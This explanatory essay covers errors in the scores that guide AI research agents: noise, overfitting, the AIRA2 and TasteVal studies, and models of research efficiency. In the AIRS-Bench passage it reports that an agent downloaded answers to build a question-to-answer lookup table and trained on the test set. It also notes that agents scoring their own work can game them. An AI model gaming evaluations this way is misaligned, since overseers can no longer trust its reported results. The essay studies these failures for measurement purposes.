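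Judgement also involves several abilities. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI systems with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he did but mostly failed to pick better questions. In the shadow evaluations, the agents proposed good first ideas, tested them badly and then kept pursuing what was left of them. A researcher has to decide again after every result whether to drop a direction, so that decision would have no fixed place in a pipeline even if each ability had its own stage.

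## Errors in the score that guides the search

In most ML projects, a researcher judges each result by a score. She uses it to choose which change to keep, which branch to extend and when to give up a direction, so in a project of several hundred cycles, a small error in the score can distort several hundred decisions.

Three faults can make a score misleading. *Random noise* is luck in a single measurement, such as an unusually good training run. *Overfitting* to the validation set happens when a researcher tests her program on the same photographs so often that it comes to suit them rather than birds in general. *Gaming* happens when an agent raises its score without getting better at the task, which is easiest when the agent computes the score itself. Repeating a training run exposes noise and scoring the program on new photographs exposes overfitting, but finding gaming usually requires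 reading the code.

### How much of a winner's lead is real

The best-of-N formula assumes that the researcher can tell which candidate is best. Suppose instead that she compares each of the bold assistant's ideas with her current program on 1,000 validation photographs. The true effects of those ideas have a standard deviation of one percentage point. If exactly one of the two programs is right on about 10% of the photographs, the measured difference has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.10/1000} = 0.01$, also one point.

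The best-scoring idea is probably good, and it was probably lucky too. If true effects and errors both follow bell curves, with standard deviations $s$ and $e$, the real share of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

Here the share is one half. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies this result to AI systems that improve themselves. Animal breeders have long used a similar formula to predict how much of a prize animal's advantage its offspring will inherit.

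| Ideas tested | Winner's measured lead (points) | Winner's real lead | Real lead if scores had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Testing more ideas still helps, but the overstatement grows along with the real lead, from 1.09 points to 2.29.

The expected true quality of the winner is the best-of-N formula with one more factor:

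$$\mu + s\, e_N\, r, \qquad r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between measured and true quality. It is expensive to make up for a low $r$ with more candidates. When errors vary as much as the ideas do, the researcher needs about 42 candidates to do as well as she would with ten and a perfect score. When errors vary twice as much, she needs about 2,000.

### A small error in every cycle

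In a loop, each winner becomes the starting point for the next cycle. Suppose the bird project has used up its easy gains. The average change now lowers accuracy by 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 16% of changes help. Each comparison also has a random error of 0.1. The researcher retrains and rescores both programs for each comparison and keeps any change that seems to help.

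After 100 cycles she has kept about 24 changes, and the gains in her log add up to 2.0 points, but her program is 0.2 points worse than when she started. With error-free scores she would have kept 16 changes and gained 0.83 points.

She could require a larger measured gain before accepting a change. If $\mu$ is the average effect of a proposed change, the best cutoff for a single cycle in Hu and Tang's model is $-\mu e^2/s^2$, which is 0.1 points here. With that cutoff she keeps about eight changes, and her true gain is 0.25 points.

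Hu and Tang also ran loops in which small language models rewrote their own instructions for answering questions, such as school mathematics problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of selection questions. The researchers measured true accuracy on 600 other questions. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements. By the end, the selection score exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

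Stricter acceptance rules, including cutoffs like those just described, did not beat the simple rule over whole runs. One possible reason is what Hu and Tang call *lock-in*. When a version wins by luck, later versions have to beat its inflated score, which already acts somewhat like a raised cutoff. Their data are consistent with this explanation, but they did not isolate the cause.

Using more selection questions made the scores more accurate, but it raised true accuracy only in sorting questions by type, not in solving mathematics problems. An accurate score helps only if the model proposes better instructions. These experiments used small models editing short instructions, and full ML projects may behave differently. To report a loop's progress, Hu and Tang suggest scoring the starting and final versions on questions not used for selection. With 64 such questions, the bias disappears on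 average, though a single estimate is still off by about six points.

### Overfitting to one validation set

Repeated use of one validation set can inflate the score more than luck in picking a winner does. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 programs that guess at random whether a photograph shows a gull, and scores them on 1,000 validation photographs, half of them of gulls. The best program will score about 55% by luck. But if the agent reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 1,000, the vote will score about 79% on the validation photographs and 50% on new ones. The agent needs only the scores to do this, because each one gives a little information about the right answers.

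No sensible researcher would do that, but an agent that keeps adjusting its method to a score can gradually end up doing the same thing. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of how to test AI agents that operate computers, gives a clear example. A coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. It had data from six models and could see only the average error when it predicted each of the six from the other five. Over 34 candidate methods, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

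Six models are a very small validation set, so a search scored on them can overfit. ML research seems to have this problem much less, even though an agent that repeatedly queries the same validation set could in principle end up with a score far from its true performance. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) investigates what property of ordinary research keeps the gap small.

Zou and colleagues define the gap both as the validation gain minus the test gain and as the absolute value of that difference. A positive gap is a sign of overfitting, while a negative one suggests that the test data are harder. If one run has a gap of +0.05 and another of −0.05, the average absolute gap is 0.05, although the runs show no overfitting on average.

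### Agents that compute their own scores

Many research agents choose their own validation data, write their own scoring code and report the result, so a bug in that code can control the search. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Its program stored the correct outcomes as names but set the scoring function to use the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function could not match them and returned an error of 0.0, a perfect score, for any predictions. Greedy search would never replace such a program, because no other program could score better.

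That agent was not trying to cheat, but its score had the same effect as one obtained by cheating. Other agents do take shortcuts, and better scoring code does not prevent every shortcut.

### AIRA2 before and after a change in scoring

AIRA2 is Meta's successor to AIRA, the agent Toledo and colleagues used to compare search policies. Hambardzumyan and colleagues designed it to remove three bottlenecks in AIRA.

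The older agent waited for each experiment to finish on a single GPU, so on heavy tasks it could test only one to 20 candidates a day. AIRA2 gives each of eight workers its own GPU, and a central program assigns each worker a new job as soon as that worker is free. In this evolutionary search, the central program picks one or two earlier candidates, favoring high-ranking ones, and the worker modifies or combines them.

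Each worker is also a coding agent, whereas the older agent's language model had to answer each instruction in one go.

The remaining bottleneck was the gap between validation and test scores. In Toledo and colleagues' experiments, choosing the final program by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. AIRA2 therefore uses *hidden consistent evaluation*, which splits the labelled data once, before the search starts, and keeps the same split for every candidate. Agents train on 80% of the data. A separate program scores their candidates on another 10%, and the agents see the scores but not the correct answers. The last 10% is used only to choose the final program.

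The researchers ran the system three times on each of 30 Kaggle competitions, for 72 hours per run. They report the average percentile an agent would have reached on the human leaderboard. They also tested the system with one component removed at a time.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, eight processors | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without hidden consistent evaluation | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
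| Four processors | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| One processor | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Single-answer instructions instead of interactive workers | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Every candidate written from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

The standard errors are about four points, so the small differences mean little. The change in evaluation is a large one. With it, the agent went on improving between 24 and 72 hours, and without it the agent stopped. (The paper's text puts the benefit at 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, slightly less than the table implies.)

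With a newer language model, Gemini 3.1 instead of 3.0, the full AIRA2 system scored 81.5 after 24 hours and 83.1 after 72. The strongest rival scored 72.7 after 24 hours, but it ran on one processor, while AIRA2 ran on eight. After three hours, when AIRA2 had used as much processor time as the rival used in 24, it scored 71.7.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the decline Toledo and colleagues saw in long searches came from noisy evaluation, not overfitting. If the agents had overfitted to the 10% that guided the search, choosing the final program by its score on it should have given worse test results as the search went on. Test results kept improving, and choosing by the untouched 10% was hardly any better. Even a perfect choice of final program would have added only about four points.

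This is good evidence that overfitting was mild over 72 hours on data of this size. It is weaker evidence that noise caused the gap, because the comparison changed several things at once. In the weaker version, agents chose their own splits and computed their own scores, so lucky splits and faulty scoring code could both have contributed. The gap was already 16.5 points after three hours, so most of the damage had little to do with long searches. The researchers expect that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

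A score can be accurate for a program and still mislead a researcher about the idea behind it. In a competition on predicting magnetic interactions between atoms, the agent AIRA2 gave its program an additional quantity to predict during training, and the score fell. Greedy search would have discarded the change. AIRA2 read the training record, saw that training had used 15 minutes of the available nine hours and that the model was still improving, and trained a larger model for longer. That program won a bronze medal, and later refinements raised it to gold.

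Hiding the evaluation did not stop the agents from finding answers elsewhere. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent research, AIRA2 beat the best recorded human result on 11. The researchers then read the code and found that only six of those results were clean. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original data from the web, built a table matching test questions to their answers, and scored a perfect 1.0 against a previous best of 0.78. On another task, it trained on a public file that turned out to be the test set. In both cases the test score, which is supposed to catch overfitting, was wrong. Five of the six clean results came from tasks on molecules or forecasting, where the agent trained its models from scratch.

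### Research without a usable score

Kaggle competitions have a score by design, but many research decisions have none, such as whether a question is worth asking or whether a new test measures what it should. For these decisions, $r$ is zero in the formula for the best of many candidates, so the search term vanishes and the best-looking of 100 candidates is on average no better than one picked at random.

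Researchers substitute the opinions of colleagues, or an easier measurement that they hope correlates with what they care about. Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out that the signal need not be a number as long as it faithfully represents the thing under study. But expert opinion is slow and expensive, and an agent that runs 100 cycles a day can't get it for each one. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations were available at any time, but they rejected every draft, so their verdicts gave the agents little help in choosing among drafts.

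Missing scores also affect how AI models learn. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to success, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as when choosing a research direction (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

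METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared models with people on both kinds of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities AI systems need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks with checkable answers that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

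The results were different where success needed judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff did not consider any of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have improved on the design task, reaching a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas the best models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Apparently a design can be just above the bar and still not be one that METR's staff would want.

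There are few such tasks, and METR mostly estimated how long they take people instead of timing anyone, as Faisal notes. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to stay hard to establish. The results also can't show why the models do worse. They may lack the skill to design a good test, or they may have it but no way to find out which of their drafts is best. A better way to separate these explanations is to use a task that has a score and hide the score from the agent, as in a trial of TasteVal described in "Measuring a component skill inside the loop".

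OpenAI reported in the same week that its models also do worse on the work its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. Faisal cites a calculation that the investor Ramez Naam made from data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In actual use, the tasks that models complete 80% of the time take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. METR's chart would suggest tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Experts disagree about what this gap means. The lack of a score is one possible reason for it, but employees may also describe their tasks badly or leave out information that a benchmark would supply.

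### How much search a score can support

A researcher with a fixed budget has to divide it between running more cycles and measuring each candidate more precisely. Suppose the bird researcher, whose average change lowers accuracy by 0.1 points, can run 400 comparisons. Each comparison requires training both the current program and the new one. If she tests each new program with four comparisons and averages the results, she halves the random error but completes only 100 cycles instead of 400.

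| Comparisons per candidate | Cycles | Gain in her log (points) | Real gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 8.0 | −0.80 |
| 2 | 200 | 2.9 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 100 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 25 | 0.2 | 0.19 |

The plan with the most impressive log is the only one that makes her program worse. If her budget doubled and she still measured each candidate once, she would lose 1.6 points instead of 0.8. If she made two or four comparisons per candidate, doubling the budget would double her gain. Her total gain is therefore the number of cycles times the average gain per cycle, which can be positive or negative depending on how well she evaluates her candidates. A composition model that credits speed and evaluation separately will not capture this interaction.

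AIRA2's results show the same dependence, though less starkly. After 24 hours, one processor with hidden consistent evaluation did as well as eight processors without it, and after 72 hours the single processor was seven points ahead.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts the percentile from the number of workers $N$ and the hours $t$:

$$P = 100 \times \frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = 0.973\, \log_{10}(2.631\,t + 1)\, \log_{10}(4.854\,N + 1)$$

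The formula accounts for 98% of the variation among runs with one, two, four and eight workers, all of which used the better evaluation. For eight workers it gives about 60, 74 and 78 after 3, 24 and 72 hours, close to the measured 59.9, 71.8 and 76.0. The runs without that evaluation reached 43, 57 and 56. The formula has no term for the quality of the score that guides the search, so it can forecast the effect of more search only for agents whose candidates get the same kind of evaluation. It predicts a gain of about four points from extending a run from one day to three, but the runs without the better evaluation gained nothing over that period.

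## Measuring a component skill inside the loop

Most tests of research skill grade a single answer. In a project, a researcher uses the same skill many times and can learn from each result, so scores on single answers can rank researchers in the wrong order.

Suppose an examiner asks two assistants for their first idea on each of many problems. The well-read assistant's ideas work 15% of the time, and the attentive assistant's ideas work 10% of the time. In a real project, the well-read assistant ignores results, so each idea he proposes still has a 15% chance of working. The attentive assistant learns from her results, and her chance rises by three percentage points after each failure. On average, he needs 6.7 cycles to find an idea that works, and she needs 5.2.

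The examiner's ranking is correct for a project that allows only one or two attempts. It becomes less useful as cycles get cheaper.

### Judging proposals without running them

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement in this one-shot form. They showed language models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. To get reliable preferences, they had pairs of researchers discuss their disagreements, then kept only the judgements the researchers were strongly confident in. They estimate that another researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did about as well as guessing.

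*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) had models write proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared these with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but fell far behind in their choice of concrete approaches.

Opus 5 looks much better when it can run experiments, and in TasteVal, the test described next, it did about as well as the best human experts. The two results are compatible because the tests cover different subjects and use different standards for what counts as right. Baig and colleagues used researchers' preferences, while TasteVal uses the score a project achieves. Each model's result on TASTE is also uncertain by about ten points, because the test has only 92 pairs. Even so, a forecaster who put the one-shot score into a pipeline formula would have badly underestimated what Opus 5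 can do with 40 hours of experiments.

A model of the loop needs five quantities:

- yield
- cost per cycle, in computing power and time
- the false-acceptance rate
- improvement after feedback, the amount by which earlier results raise the yield of later cycles
- timing of abandonment, the number of failed cycles after which the researcher drops a direction

### A fixed coder and a changing researcher

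Jaffe and Sherburn published TasteVal in October 2026. Each of its eight tasks gives a problem and a score to improve, in areas such as choosing training text, training language models and predicting human preferences. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, called the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the outcome. The Coder is Claude Opus 4.8 for everyone who attempts a task, so differences in the final score should come from the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them.

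One task that they wrote but did not use illustrates the work. The Researcher has about five billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages, and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the trained model's average error on clean text in all nine languages. A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share with no filtering, as a baseline for later experiments.

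The Researcher gets 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 GPU and 120 hours in total. It runs one experiment at a time, and time spent thinking doesn't count toward the 40 hours. It sees only its validation score, but the test score decides the result.

Two monitoring programs keep the roles apart. One rejects descriptions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, and the other sends back reports in which the Coder suggests experiments or interprets results.

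Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before the tasks, and did not allow AI help with designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the *expert baseline*. Jaffe and Sherburn then tested 20 models, with six runs per task, and averaged each model's results. Comparing these averages with the best human attempt is a demanding test for the models.

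### The compute multiplier

The *compute multiplier* measures how efficiently a researcher uses computing power for experiments:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{compute the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{compute the researcher needs to reach the same score}}$$

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each takes to reach the weaker run's final score. In their example, the expert finishes after 40 hours and a model passes the expert's final score after 20, so the model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2.

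The model in the example keeps improving after the twentieth hour. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert's final result scores 1, its final result scores 1.5. Jaffe and Sherburn call this score the *performance multiplier*. It is not adjusted for how much compute the model used.

If the model is weaker than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, has a compute multiplier of 0.07, so the expert needed about 2.8 hours to reach the score o1 reached in 40.

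They combine tasks with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 16 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 2. A direct comparison with the experts can't distinguish among very weak models, which all fall below the experts' first submission, or show how far a strong model exceeds the experts' best score. They therefore compare each model with whichever of GPT-4, the experts and Opus 5 is closest to it in release date, and convert the result into expert units.

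### Faster progress in compute than in final scores

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier | Experiments proposed per run | Experiments cancelled per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 | 23.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 | 25.3 | 0.1 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 48.8 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 37.2 | 0.2 |
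| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 22.5 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 84.8 | 0 |

Opus 5.5 was the best model, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because the multipliers on individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing everyone on the other seven gives nearly the same figure, 2.25. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly salary.

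The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier shows no significant acceleration and has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (interval 8.4 to 29.8).

The likely reason for the difference is that scores rise quickly at the start of a run and slowly at the end. Suppose the expert's score on a task is 0.5 after 5 hours, 0.8 after 10, 0.95 after 20 and 1 after 40. Four weaker or equal models would then compare with the expert as follows:

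| Model's final score | Time the expert needed to reach it | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 hours | 0.125 |
| 0.80 | 10 hours | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 20 hours | 0.5 |
| 1.00 | 40 hours | 1 |

The compute multiplier doubles with each row, but the rise in final score needed for each doubling shrinks from 60% to 19% to 5%. If models' final scores doubled steadily every 14.6 months, the three doublings of the multiplier would take about 10, 3.6 and 1.1 months. The compute multiplier can therefore accelerate sharply while models improve at a constant rate.

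The effect continues above the expert's level. A multiplier of 2.3 means reaching the expert's final score after about 17 of the 40 hours, and even a very good researcher may gain only a little more in the remaining 23. Comparing models with references near their own level does not remove the effect, since the references' scores presumably flatten too. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the recent doubling time gets longer when they cut all runs short, as expected if the curves flatten.

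The compute multiplier can still be correct when the curve flattens. It is the more useful measure for a laboratory that wants a given result sooner, while the final score is more useful for one that wants the best result from a fixed budget. The three-month doubling does not mean that the quality of the research doubles every three months.

### One agent or two

Separating the Researcher from the Coder could hide some of a model's ability, because the Researcher never sees the code or the detailed logs. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by giving Opus 4.8 both jobs. Its compute multiplier was 0.80 as a single agent and 0.84 with separate roles, and the interval for the ratio of the two is 0.69 to 1.67.

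The single agent, though, launched about three times as many training jobs but scored its work about half as often, and it was slightly more likely to pursue validation gains that were due to chance. It cost $101 per run instead of $190.

This modestly supports testing taste separately and then combining it with coding skill. Opus 4.8 was also the Coder, so its coding ability was nearly the same in both arrangements, and a simple composition model would predict equal results. A more informative comparison would use a model whose taste is much better than its coding, or the reverse. If such a model did much worse alone than its two scores would predict, the interaction between the skills would matter. Jaffe and Sherburn did not run that comparison, and warn that a different Coder could change both the multipliers and their rate of growth.

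### Hiding the score

METR's comparisons did not explain why models do worse on work with no checkable answer. A variant of TasteVal helps to explain this by keeping the task and hiding the score. On four tasks, the Researcher lost access to the validation data, the validation scores and the scoring program. It knew that a hidden score existed but not how to calculate it.

| Model | Score visible | Score hidden | Share kept |
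|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% |

Neither drop is statistically significant, since the intervals for the share kept run from 19% to 104% for Opus 5 and from 13% to 110% for Opus 4.5. The experts worked with a visible score, so the models' multipliers would probably be higher against experts working under the same conditions as the models.

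If the halving is real, a model's measured skill depends on a score that someone else provides. Without that score, the models built their own evaluation data in almost every run. Opus 5 often built it from public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly held out part of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the test score poorly. Building a good substitute for a missing score is therefore also a research skill, and the ordinary version of TasteVal doesn't test it.

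### Luck, reasoning and prediction

The strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied between identical training runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Its compute multiplier was still 1.72, but the TasteVal tasks are designed to have little scoring noise. On noisier tasks, the same habit could lead it to keep many useless or harmful changes.

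Fable 5.1 tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually tested a single change. It seldom dropped an idea while an experiment was running, and usually cancelled experiments only when there was a bug.

More reasoning makes the experiments more efficient. With low, medium and maximum reasoning effort, Opus 5 had compute multipliers of 0.58, 0.97 and 1.29. Jaffe and Sherburn then changed the program around the model so that the model could not sit idle during an experiment until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as Opus 5 at maximum effort, though the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, is consistent with no improvement. It also cost 53% more in total. With this change, the model often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result, listed conditions for stopping an experiment early, and read more widely.

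The compute multiplier counts only the hours of the processor that runs the experiments, so some of this gain comes from using more compute on the model's thinking to save compute on experiments. That tradeoff is worthwhile when experiments are slow or expensive, as in much of ML research, but a model that thinks longer does not necessarily lower the total cost.

A researcher who could predict an experiment's result would not have to run it. To test this ability, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. The models saw the task, the planned experiment and the results before it. Jaffe and Sherburn measured errors relative to how much the score usually changed from one experiment to the next in that run. Guessing that the score will stay the same gives an error of 0.608, and random variation in training and scoring alone would leave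 an error of at least 0.211.

Models have closed about half of that gap, and would close 90% of it by October 2030 if the fitted trend continued. This improvement should make each research cycle more productive, because newer models can skip experiments whose outcome they already know. But even the best models still need to run most of their experiments to find out what happens.

### Is this research taste?

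One objection to TasteVal is that it measures how well a model optimises a given metric, which isn't what researchers mean by taste. *TastyBench*, a 2025 proposal for measuring research taste in language models, separates *strategic taste*, choosing which mountain to climb, from *tactical taste*, choosing how to climb it. TasteVal doesn't test strategic taste, because the model is given the metric to optimise.

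The models' solutions partly support the objection. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5 sort 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. *Tuned* submissions followed an existing recipe, *composed* ones combined published parts in a new way, and *modified* ones changed the structure of at least one part. None qualified as *invented*, which required a structural component absent from the literature. About 1,600 more experiments from the most successful runs contained no inventions either.

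None of the experts' submissions were inventions, though; 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The absence of inventions may therefore show only that careful combination works better than novelty in 40 hours on a well-defined task. Among the models, too, composed and modified submissions were more common in runs with high compute multipliers. Opus 5.5 did the same kind of work as the experts with less compute.

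The objection is stronger against broad claims that others might base on the result. Hall and Myers mention analyses in which AI's "ability to self-direct research" now doubles every three months. Models don't choose their own problems in TasteVal, and that is where the newest models mostly fell short in Hall and Myers's own test. A compute multiplier above 1 is also compatible with the weak results the agents produced when Owen and Bye asked them for a new training technique.

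Jaffe and Sherburn describe TasteVal as a test of the experimental part of taste and accept most of these limits. Their tasks have fast, accurate scoring, need only one processor and don't require researchers to coordinate. They say progress so far has come from "shallow and moderate optimization" and may slow if further gains require new ideas. Because leading labs run many experiments in parallel, a measure based on one experiment at a time may also overstate or understate how quickly taste is improving there.

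Other limits suggest that the results are too low. Jaffe and Sherburn did little to tune the programs around the models, and they spent about a thirtieth as much on each model as on an expert. Outsiders can't easily check the results, since the tasks remain secret to keep solutions out of future models' training data.

These limits matter because forecasters treat taste as a factor that multiplies compute. The AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will surpass people, includes the possibility that better taste alone could make AI research speed up. When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's recent growth rate into the model, the probability of this rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the result a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the skills TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as those it measures.

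### A composition model for the loop

Together, the five quantities give the average compute a researcher uses for each good result. Suppose she works on one direction at a time, and a share $w$ of directions are workable. In a workable direction, her $j$-th cycle produces a good candidate with probability $y_j$, and she always recognises it. She accepts a bad candidate with probability $f$. If she has accepted nothing after $m$ cycles, she drops the direction and starts another. Each cycle takes $c$ hours of compute.

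The probability that she is still searching when the $j$-th cycle of a workable direction begins is

$$R_j = \prod_{i<j} (1 - y_i)(1 - f)$$

The chance that a direction ends in a good result, $A$, and the average number of cycles she spends on a direction, $D$, are

$$A = w \sum_{j=1}^{m} y_j R_j, \qquad D = w \sum_{j=1}^{m} R_j + (1 - w) \sum_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f)^{j-1}$$

Her average compute per good result is then

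$$H = \frac{cD}{A}$$

and her compute multiplier relative to another researcher is the other researcher's $H$ divided by hers.

Suppose half of her directions are workable. Her yield in a workable direction is 0.10 in the first cycle and rises by 0.05 after each failure. She accepts 5% of bad candidates, gives up after three cycles, and uses two hours of compute per cycle. Then $A$ is 0.183, $D$ is 2.70 and $H$ is 29.5 hours. The table shows what happens when she improves.

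| Change | Hours per good result | Accepted candidates that are good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 59% |
| Yield is 0.05 higher in every cycle | 22.7 | 66% |
| Each cycle takes one hour instead of two | 14.7 | 59% |
| She accepts 2.5% of bad candidates instead of 5% | 29.3 | 75% |
| Yield rises by 0.10 after each failure instead of 0.05 | 23.0 | 66% |
| She gives up after six cycles instead of three | 25.8 | 63% |
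| All five changes | 9.6 | 82% |

The five changes, made one at a time, give compute multipliers of 1.30, 2.00, 1.00, 1.28 and 1.14, whose product is 3.8. Making all five at once gives only 3.1 because some of the improvements overlap. A researcher who finds a good candidate sooner has less to gain from waiting longer.

Improving one skill can also hurt when another is missing. Waiting six cycles instead of three saves this researcher 3.7 hours per good result. If her yield stayed at 0.10 because she learned nothing from failures, waiting six cycles would instead add about three hours, and her best policy would be to drop each direction after one failed cycle.

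Better judgement of results appears to save almost no time in the hours column, because the model leaves out the time she would lose by building on a bad result. If each false acceptance wasted another 20 hours before she discovered the mistake, halving the number of false acceptances would cut the total from 43 hours to 36.

The model leaves out parallel branches, the size of improvements, deadlines, and the time it takes to start a new direction. The main difficulty in using it is that nobody has measured all five quantities for the same researcher on the same work.

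| Quantity | Existing measurements |
|---|---|
| Yield | Safdar and Saadeldin's agent kept 32% of its changes, though some were probably lucky |
| Cost per cycle | In TasteVal, about 1.7 hours of compute per experiment for Opus 5.5 and 0.9 for the best experts |
| False-acceptance rate | Iyengar measured it for automatic checks of mathematics and code, but not for conclusions about experiments |
| Improvement after feedback | Gupta and colleagues compared real with shuffled results in choosing genes |
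| Timing of abandonment | TasteVal counts cancelled experiments, and the shadow evaluations describe a few dropped directions |

TasteVal's compute multiplier measures the combined effect of these quantities, with coding held fixed. It shows that Opus 5.5 needs less compute than an expert on this kind of task, but not whether the cause is better ideas, better use of results or better timing. Opus 5.5 ran about half as many experiments as the best experts, and each used nearly twice as much compute, so its advantage probably did not come from using less compute per experiment.

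Some of the missing numbers could come from the existing TasteVal records. Every submission has both a validation score and a test score, so Jaffe and Sherburn could count how often a change improved the test score and how often a researcher kept a change that improved only the validation score. Measuring improvement after feedback would take new runs in which some researchers receive shuffled results. Measuring abandonment would require a second researcher to continue the directions the first one dropped, to find out how many would have worked.
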